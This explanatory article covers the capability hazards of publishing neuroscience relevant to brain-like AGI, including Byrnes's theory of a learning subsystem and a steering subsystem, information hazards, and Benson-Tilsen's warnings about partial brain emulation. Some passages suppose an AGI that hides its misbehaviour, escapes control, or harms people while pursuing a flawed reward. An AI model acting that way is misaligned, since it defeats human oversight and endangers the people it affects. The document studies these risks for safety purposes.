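# Capability hazards of publishing neuroscience relevant to brain-like AGI

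## Why knowledge about the brain could be dangerous to publish

Some researchers in AI safety, which aims to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, study neuroscience because future AI may learn and think much as the human brain does. Anyone who wants to make such a system safe will need to understand how it works, but that understanding would also help people build it, whether or not it is safe.

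A safety researcher might work out part of how the cortex learns, such as a rule for how its neurons adjust their connections after a wrong prediction. The cortex is the folded outer layer of the brain, which people use to see, speak and plan. If she posts the rule online, other safety researchers can check it and use it to anticipate how a brain-like AI would behave, but engineers at an AI company can also test it in their next model. If she keeps the rule to herself, a neuroscience laboratory may publish it next year anyway, and until then nobody will catch her mistakes.

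### Brain-like AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical AGI that learns and thinks using principles similar to those of the human brain. Much of the writing on its safety comes from Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the nonprofit Astera Institute. About half of the fifteen chapters in his *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* are about neuroscience.

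Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, are a different kind of AI. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes attributes their abilities overwhelmingly to imitating human text, and he does not expect that method to reach AGI. He puts superintelligent brain-like AGI 5 to 25 years away, but says it might take more or less time. Many AI researchers think large language models will reach AGI without borrowing from the brain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an otherwise favourable account of Byrnes's ideas, acknowledges that if these researchers are right, his model of the brain has little to offer AI safety. Publishing would also be less hazardous in that case, because developers would have less use for the brain's methods.

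Byrnes thinks the brain runs a form of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program tries out actions and receives a number, the reward, that scores the results. The reward function is the rule that sets this number. For chess, a programmer might write one that gives 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for anything else. The learning algorithm is the rule that adjusts the program's internal settings in response to experience. It makes moves that led to a win more likely and moves that led to a loss less likely. Over a great many games, a program that began with random moves learns to play well, although its programmer never explained any strategy to it.

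A programmer can change the reward function without changing the learning algorithm. Byrnes notes in *Two subsystems*, the third chapter of his series, that the same algorithm can master chess with one reward signal and Go with another. He also notes that MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, would produce random outputs forever if its reward were always zero. A strong learning algorithm makes a system capable, and the reward function determines what the system uses that capability for. A capability insight (a finding that makes more powerful AI easier to build) is therefore more likely to come from research on how the brain learns than from research on what it finds rewarding. How far that holds in practice is one of the main points in dispute.

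### Byrnes's two subsystems

Byrnes maps this distinction onto anatomy. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the chapter before *Two subsystems*, he argues that more than 90% of the human brain by volume starts life useless to its owner. At first, its signals help the animal no more often than chance would. It becomes useful only as it learns. He calls this part the learning subsystem. It has three main components:

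- the cortex, in a broad sense that takes in the hippocampus and part of the amygdala as well as the familiar outer layer;
- the striatum, a set of structures deep in the brain, again broadly defined;
- the cerebellum, at the back of the head, which makes up about 10% of the adult brain.

In Byrnes's account of learning from scratch, genes still supply the learning algorithm, the large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as how fast each region learns. He compares this to an artificial neural network, whose designers choose its structure and training method but start it with random connection strengths.

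The remaining tenth or less is the steering subsystem, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. It works from birth, following evolved rules encoded in the genome. Some of those rules produce behaviour directly. For example, mice have a brainstem circuit that detects a bird overhead and connects directly to another that makes them run. Other rules send signals to the learning subsystem, including the rewards it learns from. Byrnes calls the components of the brain's reward function, such as those behind hunger, pain and social feeling, "innate drives". A goal like getting out of debt develops from these drives together with everything a person has learned about money.

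This arrangement would explain how similar learning machinery can produce very different animals. In Byrnes's deliberately simplified example, the human brainstem might reward the cortex for gaining social status, while a squirrel's brainstem might reward its cortex for burying nuts in autumn. Each cortex then learns whatever skills lead to its rewards.

How much a single publication could give away depends partly on how simple the brain's learning algorithm is. A learning algorithm is far simpler than what it learns. For example, a comparatively simple training procedure produces the intricate patterns inside a trained neural network. Byrnes expects the same of the cortex. He reasons that its learning rules must rely on very general regularities, such as the tendency of patterns to recur, because people can learn subjects as remote from human evolution as quantum mechanics. He does not rule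 out that scientists will understand the learning subsystem well enough for AGI within 20 years, or even 5, but says it could also take 100. If the algorithm is as compact as he thinks, one blog post could contain a sizeable part of what a developer lacks. If the cortex instead depends on a great deal of specialised inherited machinery, any one finding would be less useful to an AI company.

### What neuroscientists think of the hypothesis

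The two-subsystem picture is a hypothesis, and Byrnes says he finds it hard to tell how widely neuroscientists share it. By his account, most have never asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch. He says the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly explicitly supports the idea that the cortex learns from scratch. He thinks Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, who both base theories of intelligence on the cortex, would probably agree with most of his view. The closest match he has found in print is *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology* (2017), in which George Ellis and Mark Solms divide the brain into "hard-wired" and "soft-wired" domains along a similar boundary.

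On the other side, Byrnes places most evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialised innate modules. He expects the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum to disagree with him too. Other opponents compare the newborn cortex to a neural network that evolution has already trained, so that it can do useful things from the start. Byrnes sorted the field this way himself, and he guessed what several of the people on both sides would say.

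Some of the evidence on whether the cortex learns from scratch comes from newborns. If it does, any useful behaviour present at birth must come from elsewhere in the brain. Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. Their view fits the hypothesis, but experiments on newborns are hard to interpret. For example, researchers have argued for decades over whether a baby who sticks out her tongue at an adult is imitating the adult or would respond the same way to a flashing light.

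A count of cell types offers separate support for the theory. An essay in Asterisk cites a 2023 *Nature* paper by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is what one would expect if evolution had put most of its detailed instructions there and left the cortex as a more generic learner, but it does not establish that the cortex has no useful skills at birth. The essay is enthusiastic about the theory but calls it "far from validated in its details".

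Byrnes's two subsystems may also remind readers of the "triune brain", a theory from the 1960s and 1970s in which a mammalian neocortex sits on top of an older "lizard brain". Neuroscientists have since discarded that theory, and Byrnes rejects it too, particularly its claim that the layers evolved one after another. In his model, the earliest vertebrates already had simple forms of both subsystems half a billion years ago.

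### Why brain-like AGI worries its students

The programmers of a brain-like AGI would have to write its reward function, and they could write anything they liked. Byrnes argues that human compassion depends on particular innate drives, which some capable people seem to lack, so an AGI without those drives could be highly competent and indifferent to whether people live or die. Nobody yet knows what reward function would prevent this.

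The worry about publication is therefore largely that developers will learn how the cortex learns before anyone knows what to put in the reward function. They would then be able to build a capable system without knowing how to make it safe. People usually describe this worry using two older ideas from the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

### Information hazards and the order of discovery

An information hazard is a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced this definition along with a long catalogue of types. The definition excludes falsehoods because the ways they do harm are already familiar. The researcher's finding about the cortex would be what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, a general idea that creates risk even without a detailed specification. His example is the idea of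 using nuclear fission to make a bomb, which might be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs.

The finding would also pose a development hazard, Bostrom's term for the harm that can follow when progress in some field gives people new capabilities. The engineers who read her post may mean well and still build something they cannot control. Bostrom gives the example of physicists whose basic research on quantum theory and particles laid the groundwork for the atomic bomb, though many had entered the field for the joy of discovery. He also lists neuroscience among the sciences that may help AI pioneers.

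Bostrom thinks that the best response to an information hazard is in many cases to do nothing, because the benefits of information often far outweigh its harms and ignorance has dangers of its own.

Differential technological development is the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, so that they arrive in a safer order. Bostrom coined the phrase in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that if a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to stop people from developing it, since many governments act independently and none can watch everyone. But people can influence how fast each technology develops and perhaps which comes first. In biotechnology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

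In *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended Bostrom's idea from technologies to knowledge. Their principle, differential intellectual progress, is that people should prioritize intellectual progress that reduces risk over progress that increases it. For AI, they wanted work on safety to outpace work on capability. Their version fits neuroscience better than Bostrom's because a theory of the cortex is not a technology, though it may bring one closer.

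Neither principle identifies which findings are protective. In 2002 Bostrom himself counted superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, despite its dangers, because it could help with other threats such as nanotechnology. People who accept the principle can still disagree about which brain research is protective. A theory of how the hypothalamus produces kindness looks protective, but a safety researcher might need parts of a theory of cortical learning, which looks dangerous, to make use of it.

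### Studying, publishing and promoting

People discussing hazardous neuroscience often conflate three decisions: whether to study a question, whether to publish the answer, and whether to fund or promote work on it. Different people make these decisions at different times, and someone can support one while opposing another.

Researchers have to decide whether to study a question before they know the answer. A researcher who never investigates cortical learning has nothing to leak, but she also gives up whatever the answer would have taught her about safety. If she does find the answer, she can still choose how much of it to share and with whom. Byrnes addresses both publication and study in one passage of *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*. He chooses to say relatively little there about the details of the brain's learning algorithms, because he thinks they contribute a lot to AI's capabilities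 and very little to its safety. He also wishes that everyone would stop studying those details until safety research has made much more progress.

Funding and promotion can affect risk even when nothing is secret. A foundation that pays for research on the hypothalamus instead of the cortex changes what scientists will know in ten years without censoring any of them. Bostrom observes that society can respond to an information hazard without bans or secrecy, by investing less in discovering and spreading certain kinds of information. He also warns of attention hazards, where pointing to an especially potent idea raises the risk even if the idea is already published. Someone might therefore decline to recommend a paper on cortical learning to AI engineers, even if they see no reason to withdraw it.

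There are three broad positions on these choices. Byrnes favours studying the brain's innate drives and sharing the results, but not studying its learning algorithms. Advocates of wider restraint would withhold more, because they doubt that brain research divides so neatly into safe and dangerous parts. Advocates of open publication would share most findings, because they think withholding them delays AI developers very little and deprives safety research of criticism and collaborators.

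## The case for studying the brain's drives and leaving its learning algorithms alone

Byrnes wants researchers to think about the order of discoveries before they choose what to study. In the first chapter of his series, revised in June 2026, he argues that there are several routes to AGI, and that researchers who simply follow their own interest only speed the field along the route it is already on, even if that route is dangerous.

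Applied to neuroscience, his argument has eight premises, and a reader could accept some and reject others:

1. Someone may build an AGI that learns and thinks much as the human brain does.
2. Researchers can influence which parts of the brain people understand first.
3. How the brain learns and how it computes reward are largely separate questions.
4. Knowing how the brain learns would bring AGI much closer, while knowing how it computes reward would not.
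5. Developers of brain-like AGI will need to know what reward function to write, and human social instincts are a good place to look for ideas.
6. Without a deliberate effort to change course, neuroscientists will understand learning first.
7. It is better for people to understand learning later, because safety research needs the time.
8. Holding back work on learning buys enough time to justify what safety research loses by it.

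Byrnes concludes that safety researchers should study the brain's drives, publish what they find, and leave its learning algorithms alone. He argues openly for most of the premises behind this conclusion, but only implies the last one by choosing to say little about learning.

### How Byrnes rates the research

In *Conclusion*, the fifteenth and final chapter of the series, Byrnes lists eight open research problems and rates his enthusiasm for each with up to five stars. Several concern alignment, the task of giving an AI the motives its makers intend. While explaining one rating in the January 2026 revision, he gives a ninth programme "negative 5 stars".

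| Research programme | Stars | What Byrnes hopes for or fears |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineering human social instincts | 5 | An account of how people come to care about each other, as a guide for AGI |
| Handling unfamiliar cases | 5 | An AGI that extends ideas such as "helpful" in ways people would endorse |
| Proving anything about the meaning of an AGI's learned concepts | 5 | Confidence about what the AGI is trying to do |
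| Solving the whole problem | 5 | One plan that joins the separate pieces |
| Designing reward functions | 4 | Dozens of new ideas about what to reward (5 stars for work aimed at alignment) |
| Checking Byrnes's neuroscience | 3 | Evidence on whether his theory of the brain is true |
| Building a large store of knowledge that people can read | 3 | Help in interpreting an AGI's concepts, if developers use it |
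| Building a secure, easy-to-use sandbox | 3 | A contained place for an immature AGI to learn |
| Unravelling the brain's learning algorithms | −5 | The ability to build brain-like AGI long before anyone can use it safely |

Byrnes's policy of leaving the brain's learning algorithms alone discourages some of the research that could show whether its own scientific basis is sound. He writes that readers should throw out the whole series if his claims about the brain are wrong, and he knows of no careful, well-researched analysis of those claims. He still takes two stars off the priority rating for checking them. He takes off the first because he is confident the claims will hold up, though he calls this confidence unjustifiable, and the second because many parts of the check come "uncomfortably close" to working out the learning algorithms. For example, a scientist who wants to know whether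 the cortex really learns from scratch may have to look closely at how it learns.

### Why the order matters

If neuroscientists work out the cortex before the brain's drives, programmers will have a powerful learning algorithm but will not know what reward function would make an AI care about anyone. Byrnes expects them to proceed as reinforcement learning researchers always have, by trying an obvious reward function, seeing whether the AI does anything impressive, switching it off if it misbehaves, and adjusting the code. This works while the AI is weak, but once it can hide its misbehaviour or escape control, a failed attempt could be catastrophic.

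If people understand social instincts first, the programmers who get a brain-like learning algorithm working can use that knowledge. In the 2025 edition of *My AGI safety research*, an annual review of his work, Byrnes imagines them searching the literature for a reward function that still works at the new level of capability, and he sees his job as making sure they find one. He would like social instincts to be understood very long before the algorithm is discovered, because he expects that getting from a working brain-like algorithm to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will take little further research.

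Developers would still have to notice the problem in time, look for help and take the advice, and Byrnes is not optimistic that they will. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he writes that the vast majority of people working towards brain-like AGI either dismiss the possibility of human extinction or believe an inadequate plan will prevent it. He thinks safety researchers will be lucky if such developers consult his writings at all.

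Human social instincts also might not work in a machine. In the 2025 review, Byrnes says his biggest worry about this approach is that the instincts may have good effects only in an agent that runs at human speed, lives in human society and faces others of comparable power. He doubts that developers could give an AGI similar conditions. If he is right, research on social drives might be harmless but less useful than its five-star rating suggests.

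### What neuroscientists study now

Byrnes divides research on reinforcement learning in the brain into two questions: how the learning algorithm works, and what exactly the reward function is. When a person burns her hand on a stove and then avoids touching it again, the first question is how the burn changed her later behaviour. The second is how her brain classified the burn as bad, and what else it classifies that way.

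He considers the questions more or less independent. To study how rats learn, for example, an experimenter needs only one thing that rats like and one that they dislike, such as cheese and electric shocks. She does not need to know everything else that rats care about.

Byrnes has the impression that neuroscientists have written many thousands of papers on how the brain learns and practically none that directly address the reward function. He thinks almost all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms work on the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. They are interested in the hypothalamus and brainstem only at the few places where these connect directly to the learning system, such as the ventral tegmental area, a small midbrain region with many dopamine neurons. These researchers mainly want to know how a reward signal changes what an animal has learned, whereas Byrnes wants to know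 how the brain calculated the signal.

Byrnes does not support this impression with a count of papers, and whether it is right depends largely on what "directly" means. By his own account, scientists have abundant data on the hypothalamic circuits for hunger, because those circuits matter for obesity. They have also found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression and parenting. A neuroscientist could reasonably call all of this research on innate drives. But Byrnes's complaint is partly about missing explanations. He told a reader of his final chapter that someone taking a neuroscience doctorate might learn many facts about the hypothalamus but would almost certainly not fit them into a theory of how the brain calculates rewards.

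The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of tiny cell groups with distinct roles, and Byrnes notes in the 2024 edition of *My AGI safety research* that scientists have yet to measure most of them. The cortex is much more uniform, so a single good theory might explain a large part of it. He therefore thinks the cortex is easier to understand, and even if researchers divided their effort equally, they might arrive at a theory of learning first. He supports research on connectomes partly because he expects them to help much more with understanding the hypothalamus and brainstem than with understanding the learning algorithms.

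### Whether to understand the cortex sooner or later

Someone could agree that researchers should understand the brain's drives before its learning algorithms and still want both discoveries soon. Byrnes weighs three considerations about timing. The decisive one for him is that researchers will have more time to learn how to make AGI safe if it arrives later.

The value of this extra time depends on how many people use it. In his final chapter, Byrnes cites an estimate of about $150 million a year for worldwide AGI safety funding, based on data through 2024, though he warns that any such total depends on what counts as safety research. Almost all of it goes to governance and work on large language models. He thinks technical alignment research on other kinds of AI, including his own research, probably gets well under 1%, or less than $1.5 million a year. An extra year would therefore add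 very little safety work on brain-like AGI unless the field grows.

If the cortex is understood later, it is also more likely that someone will reach AGI first by an unrelated method. Byrnes does not think this is a strong reason for either speed or delay. He finds other routes hard to picture, although his argument starts from the premise that several exist. When a reader asked him to compare the safety of brain-like AGI with that of AGI built from existing methods, he replied that he could imagine the latter only if its developers ended up converging on the brain-like path. He does think a model that learns purely by predicting data, without reinforcement learning, would be safer than a brain-like AGI, but he doubts it would be an AGI. If he is wrong about that, he has another reason to delay work on the cortex, because the delay would give a safer method time to succeed.

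Finally, the rest of the world will change in the meantime. Relations between countries, competition between companies and computer security could each get better or worse. Chips will probably become cheaper, unless a war destroys the factories in Taiwan. Language models will improve, and there is some chance of an engineered pandemic every year. None of this sways Byrnes strongly either way, at least compared with the value of more time for safety research.

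Others might weigh these changes differently. Cheaper chips, for example, would let more groups run a brain-like algorithm once someone discovered it, which could make a late discovery harder to control than an early one. This concern matters less on Byrnes's assumptions than on most people's, because in the scenario he uses for his 2026 notes, brain-like AGI needs so little computing power that governments would already struggle to track who was training it.

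### What Byrnes publishes under the policy

Byrnes's work on social drives shows how much detail he is willing to publish about the reward side of the brain. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, the thirteenth chapter of his series, he aimed only to indicate what kinds of algorithm researchers should look for. He later published a specific proposal, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), and posted a third version of the preprint in May 2026.

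His goal is to explain the instincts in "legible pseudocode", a readable outline of an algorithm that a programmer could turn into working code. The outline should fit how people behave, make evolutionary sense and show how neurons could carry it out.

#### The 2024 sketch

The difficulty is that, in Byrnes's theory, the cortex learns all of a person's concepts from scratch. The genome therefore cannot specify in advance which pattern of cortical activity will come to mean that a friend is sad. Yet the hypothalamus and brainstem must somehow respond to that pattern if the friend's sadness is to hurt. This is a version of what philosophers and AI researchers call the symbol grounding problem. Byrnes's solution has four ingredients:

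1. Circuits in the brainstem respond to simple signs of another person, such as a face, a way of walking or a voice. They switch on a signal that he calls "thinking of a conspecific", meaning another member of the same species.
2. Other circuits, mainly in the striatum and amygdala, learn which thoughts tend to accompany an innate reaction and can then trigger it themselves. This is why someone may feel nervous on merely hearing that there is a spider behind her. Similarly, the thought of an absent friend can switch on the signal for other people.
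3. Innate reactions also redirect attention, which affects what these circuits learn. If a woman notices a spider while daydreaming about Taylor Swift, her attention jumps to the spider. She learns to associate her alarm with spiders and not with the singer.
4. When the signal for other people comes on, attention to one's own bodily feelings drops away for a fraction of a second. The cortex is then occupied with the other person, so any feeling it represents is probably that person's. The steering subsystem can use this as evidence of how the other person feels.

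Byrnes combines these ingredients into what he calls a "compassion / spite circuit". It also needs a setting that is positive for friends and negative for enemies. In simplified form, the reward is a product of three quantities:

reward ≈ (friend or enemy) × (the other person's apparent pleasure) × (importance of the encounter)

The reward is positive if a friend seems pleased and negative if the friend seems unhappy. The sign is reversed for an enemy, so an enemy's suffering feels good. Byrnes links the importance of an encounter to a brief jump in physiological arousal, which would explain why a boss's mood can affect someone more than a neighbour's, even if she likes both. He thinks the real relationship is more complicated than multiplying the reward by arousal, because very high arousal can feel unpleasant by itself.

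The same circuit would also make people want others to like and admire them. It responds strongly to eye contact, and people who make eye contact are usually thinking about the person they are looking at. Someone whose circuit often fires at such moments will learn to value her friends' good opinion of her as well as their happiness.

Animal experiments offer only weak support for the circuit. Byrnes cites a 2015 study by Márquez and colleagues, in which rats helped other rats by choosing one arm of a T-shaped maze, and a 2014 study by Bartal and colleagues, which found that rats freed trapped companions only when they felt friendly towards them. These results are compatible with his theory, but he points out a simpler explanation. Rats may make a particular squeak when they are happy, and other rats may find the sound itself rewarding.

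Byrnes acknowledges how speculative the work becomes. He considers the first two ingredients rock-solid and feels "pretty good" about the other two, but calls his examples of specific instincts oversimplified at best. His anatomical proposals range from definite suggestions to guesses. He thinks the signal for other people probably comes from a small group of cells in the medial preoptic hypothalamus, and suggests looking for it by finding a face-detecting circuit in the brainstem, tracing its outputs, and studying the targets one at a time. For other components, such as the control of learning rates, he lists several possible mechanisms and says he does not know which is right.

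#### From social drives to reward functions

In 2025 Byrnes wrote two posts about how the proposed circuit would shape everyday life. The first concerns Sympathy Reward, the pleasure people take in a friend's pleasure and the distress they feel at a friend's distress. The second concerns Approval Reward, which arises when the friend's feelings are about oneself. He thinks Approval Reward also produces pride and concern for social norms. In a third post, *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien* (2025), he uses these ideas to explain common intuitions, such as the belief that kindness is natural.

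In 2025 Byrnes called for a field of reward function design, arguing that reinforcement learning researchers have always cared more about how to maximize a reward function than about what it should contain. The few existing ideas include rewarding a program for curiosity, giving it extra rewards that guide it towards a goal, and inferring a reward function from an agent's behaviour, and he would like dozens more. He thinks the field still lacks the theoretical language to explain how human social instincts work.

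On 8 July 2026 Byrnes published his notes on applying social drives to AGI. In them, he assumes that someone has already discovered how the cortex produces intelligence and has asked him what reward function to write. Sympathy Reward alone would be a poor answer, because an AGI that cared only about pleasure might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Approval Reward might restrain the AGI by making it take pride in honesty and in respecting people's wishes.

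He would leave out spite, perhaps by fixing the friend-or-enemy setting at positive. Even this could cause trouble, because an AGI without spite might be unable to recognise it in people.

Byrnes then considers how programmers could build the two drives. The AGI would need concepts for human emotions, and outside code would have to be able to identify those concepts. Programmers might copy the brain's method for this, or they might have the AGI watch many videos and then label the concepts they found in it. He leans towards the second method. The AGI would also have to use these concepts when it thought about people, and receive rewards as a result. The only plan he can think of for that is to imitate the brain. The AGI would watch people on video and talk with them, while ordinary video-recognition software determined whose approval counted.

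He would prefer an AGI with the temperament of a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", one that would enjoy working things out and telling people what it had learned. He expects even this plan to fail, but thinks the alternatives are worse.

The notes give a programmer options but no code she could run. Byrnes does not know how strong Sympathy Reward should be relative to other motives, and he says nobody has a comprehensive model of human emotions. His plans for 2026 included pseudocode for reward functions and training environments, so he is willing to publish more detail about the brain's drives as he works it out. A reviewer of his 2024 plans, who works on a mathematical theory of agents, doubted that he would ever find a description explicit enough to write directly into an AI, but thought the research could help connect such theories to the human brain.

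### Where the argument is open to challenge

Byrnes's policy depends on being able to explain drives without revealing much about learning. The 2024 sketch already includes claims about learning, such as when certain circuits update and what signals might train them. If research on drives regularly requires such details, the work he rates five stars could produce some of the capability insights he wants to avoid.

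He also assumes that AI developers would use a published account of how the cortex learns. If they ignore neuroscience, withholding that account prevents little harm. His case for publishing on drives would also be weaker, because he hopes developers will one day look for a reward function in that literature.

Even if developers are paying attention, someone else may soon publish what Byrnes withholds. In his July notes, he writes that most groups working towards something like brain-like AGI are strongly committed to releasing their ideas and code promptly. He includes his employer, Astera, along with Jeff Hawkins, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Rich Sutton, and practically everyone in academia. The benefit of withholding a discovery depends on how long these groups would take to make it themselves. He has to weigh that delay against the mistakes critics might have caught and the safety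 research others might have built on his findings.

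## The case for wider restraint

Byrnes's policy requires researchers to judge which findings would be dangerous before making them. Some people in AI safety doubt that anyone can do this reliably. They expect AI developers to find a use for almost any real understanding of intelligence, even if its discoverers had good intentions.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former AI alignment theorist, has developed this view in most detail for whole brain emulation, a computer program that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as its owner would. His *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) warned that even partial success could be a major and extremely dangerous advance towards AGI. In 2026 he expanded the warning into an argument that emulation research is harmful by default. He says he is nowhere near an expert in neuroscience and formed most of these opinions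 recently.

### The argument from partial emulations

Benson-Tilsen would welcome a complete emulation. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023) describes the main hope, that safety researchers could run as software, much faster than biological brains, and might be easier to trust than a language model because they began as people. An emulated person could also improve their own mind. They might damage their values in the process, or power might corrupt them, but Benson-Tilsen considers the gamble worthwhile because he thinks AGI built by other means would most likely wipe out humanity.

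He worries about everything scientists would have to learn before they could emulate a complete brain. Some scanning methods cover a large volume of brain but blur the detail, while others record a small area well. Scientists partly understand what happens inside a neuron in less than a second, as Benson-Tilsen's *Overview* notes, but know little about processes that take more than about five seconds, and thinking depends on those too. For years they would be able to reproduce only some features of the brain.

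He uses the term "partial brain emulations" for what they would have in the meantime. These are programs that reproduce some of what makes brains capable but not a whole person, as well as the knowledge and tools needed to write such programs. A partial emulation might not speak or think. For example, a simulation of a single neuron would count if it stayed accurate over long periods, because a developer could copy it many times and train the resulting network.

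AI developers are well placed to use partial progress towards brain emulation, because their job is to find uses for components of intelligence and they already have the computers and training methods. If a careful team emulated a mouse brain on the way to a human one, another group could make the emulated cortex many times larger and train it as an AI, without caring whether the result resembled a mouse or a person. *Whole brain emulation*, an article by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, lists the possible use of emulation technology to build less safe AI among the reasons for caution. It also says that people would probably emulate simple animals first, which would give society some warning.

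Researchers would probably understand the cortex before the parts of the brain that make people kind. In the *Overview*, Benson-Tilsen expects, as Byrnes does, that the varied structures beneath the cortex will take more scientific work than the cortex. A developer who used what was available halfway through an emulation project would therefore tend to get the brain's capability without the drives that make people kind.

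### The curve of harm and benefit

Benson-Tilsen describes the value of emulation research as a curve that rises steeply only when the emulation is almost complete. A project that has solved none of the problems does no harm. As it solves more of them, AI developers have more to exploit, but the emulation is still not human enough to trust, so the harm grows without added benefit. As an illustration, he puts the harmful range at 5% to 95% of the problems solved.

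Whether such research is worth doing then depends on how often projects are completed. If one in twenty were completed and the rest stalled partway, a success would have to do more than nineteen times as much good as each failure did harm. Even the successful project might finish too late, if developers had already built AGI from its earlier results.

Supporters of emulation agree that it is a long way off. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* calls human-scale emulation within our lifetime "a monumental task", and the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* counts fewer than 500 people working on emulation worldwide. A researcher interviewed by MIT's McGovern Institute said there is no scientific consensus on what would make an emulation good enough. A team could therefore wrongly believe it had reached the safe end of the curve.

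Both ends of the curve are open to dispute. *Digital people could make AI safer* suggests that the neuroscience could bring benefits long before anyone completes an emulation, for example through fast brain-computer connections that might help with alignment. At the other end, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026) doubts that a finished emulation would be obviously more trustworthy than other AI, and finds most of its value in a narrow scenario where a worldwide moratorium on AI gives the technology time to mature. This weakens the case for funding emulation. But the same analysis also considers emulations a poor starting point for superintelligence. If that is true of partial emulations as well, Benson-Tilsen's warning is weaker too, because developers would have little reason to use them.

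One critic told Benson-Tilsen that leaks hardly matter, because AI companies are advancing quickly without help from brain research. Benson-Tilsen replied that the plan makes no sense unless human brains can do something important that AI cannot. A successful project would at some point put that ability into a computer, where others might copy it.

### Could an emulation project avoid the danger?

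A project might need fewer discoveries if it used machine learning to fill gaps in its data. Nobody can record every neuron in a living human brain, and the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* says this will probably never be possible. It proposes to emulate small animals accurately, use them to train models that infer what a neuron does from its structure, and apply those models to larger brains. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain directly on human data, which scientists will collect over five years, though it notes doubts about whether this is feasible or useful.

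Benson-Tilsen thinks training would make an emulation more dangerous. Finding some algorithm that works is much easier than finding the one people use, and rewarding a program for being useful is easier than rewarding it for being human. The trained emulation might behave like a person for thirty seconds and then drift, as its inhuman way of learning changed what it thought and wanted. Its builders would also show AI companies how to turn brain data into a more capable machine.

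He is not convinced that inferring function from structure would solve this. The main example of such inference is a 2021 study by Holler and colleagues, who found that the size of a synapse (a connection between neurons) predicts its strength in part of the mouse cortex. Strength is only one electrical property, and neurons also change their shape and gene activity over minutes, hours and days. A model that left these changes out would not learn as a person does.

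Someone might instead try to copy a brain without understanding it. In principle, a scanner could record every atom and a computer could simulate them all without anyone extracting an algorithm. But a tool that can copy a whole brain can also copy a chunk of cortex. Benson-Tilsen expects that any real team would have to take shortcuts, such as testing its methods on small pieces of brain, which would produce partial emulations.

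Byrnes gives another reason for doubting the copying plan in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). He thinks simulating every low-level part would be hopelessly slow. By his account, the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 video game *Pong* in real time if it had to simulate each transistor in the original machine. If he is right, people will need to understand the brain's algorithms to run them at a useful speed, and a dataset that does not provide that understanding is less dangerous than Benson-Tilsen fears.

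A less ambitious emulation would copy only the fast electrical activity of neurons and leave out the slower processes behind learning. Benson-Tilsen thinks this might reproduce a person for a second or half a minute, but not for ten minutes, and would be about as useful as a present-day language model. One researcher suggested that many short-lived emulations could work on AI safety, each passing its results to the next. Benson-Tilsen doubts this would work with emulations that last two minutes, finds five or ten hours barely plausible, and thinks a month would probably be enough. But he guesses that an emulation accurate for six months would be about as hard to build as one that lasted indefinitely.

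The remaining option is secrecy, where a single well-funded project would share nothing until it had a complete emulation. Benson-Tilsen thinks this is implausible for research that would take many years and produce the most complex thing people have ever made. Staff would move to other employers and take their knowledge with them. Outsiders might also learn that some method works and try to reproduce it without seeing the details.

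### Exceptions

Benson-Tilsen objects to work that noticeably erodes what he calls the "security-through-obscurity" of the brain's algorithms, not to neuroscience in general. He thinks ordinary research is fairly unlikely to produce dangerous partial emulations any time soon, because the problem is so hard. Emulation projects worry him more because they cannot succeed without solving that problem.

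He also lists ways he could be wrong. Partial emulations might be harder to exploit than he thinks, or a copy of the brain's electrical activity might be both easy to make and useful. Connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons, might do more good than harm if the people doing it do not try to work out the learning algorithm. He believes this "a little bit", but notes that publishing a map could make it easier for someone else to build the emulation.

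His last exception is a world where secrecy has already failed. A company such as Flourish (Deutscher, June 2026, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*) might discover the brain's dangerous algorithms but need more time to turn them into a powerful AI. An emulation project would then reveal little that was still secret, and racing to finish one might be worthwhile.

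### Delay or preparation

Byrnes agrees with much of this. If he knew no details of a plan for emulation research, he would guess that it was harmful. But he would want to know what the project would reveal before he opposed it, and he still supports some connectome projects. He would accept a small risk of bringing AGI closer in return for a large gain in safety, and thinks the required gain should be "high but not infinite".

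Benson-Tilsen distrusts such bargains. He says many people have offered them before, with bad results, and the foundations that funded the work could not tell in advance which projects would do harm. He compares the situation to a used-car lot. The lot probably has a good car, but a buyer who cannot recognise it should shop elsewhere. Byrnes considers this an overreaction, like ignoring every warning of catastrophe because earlier ones were false.

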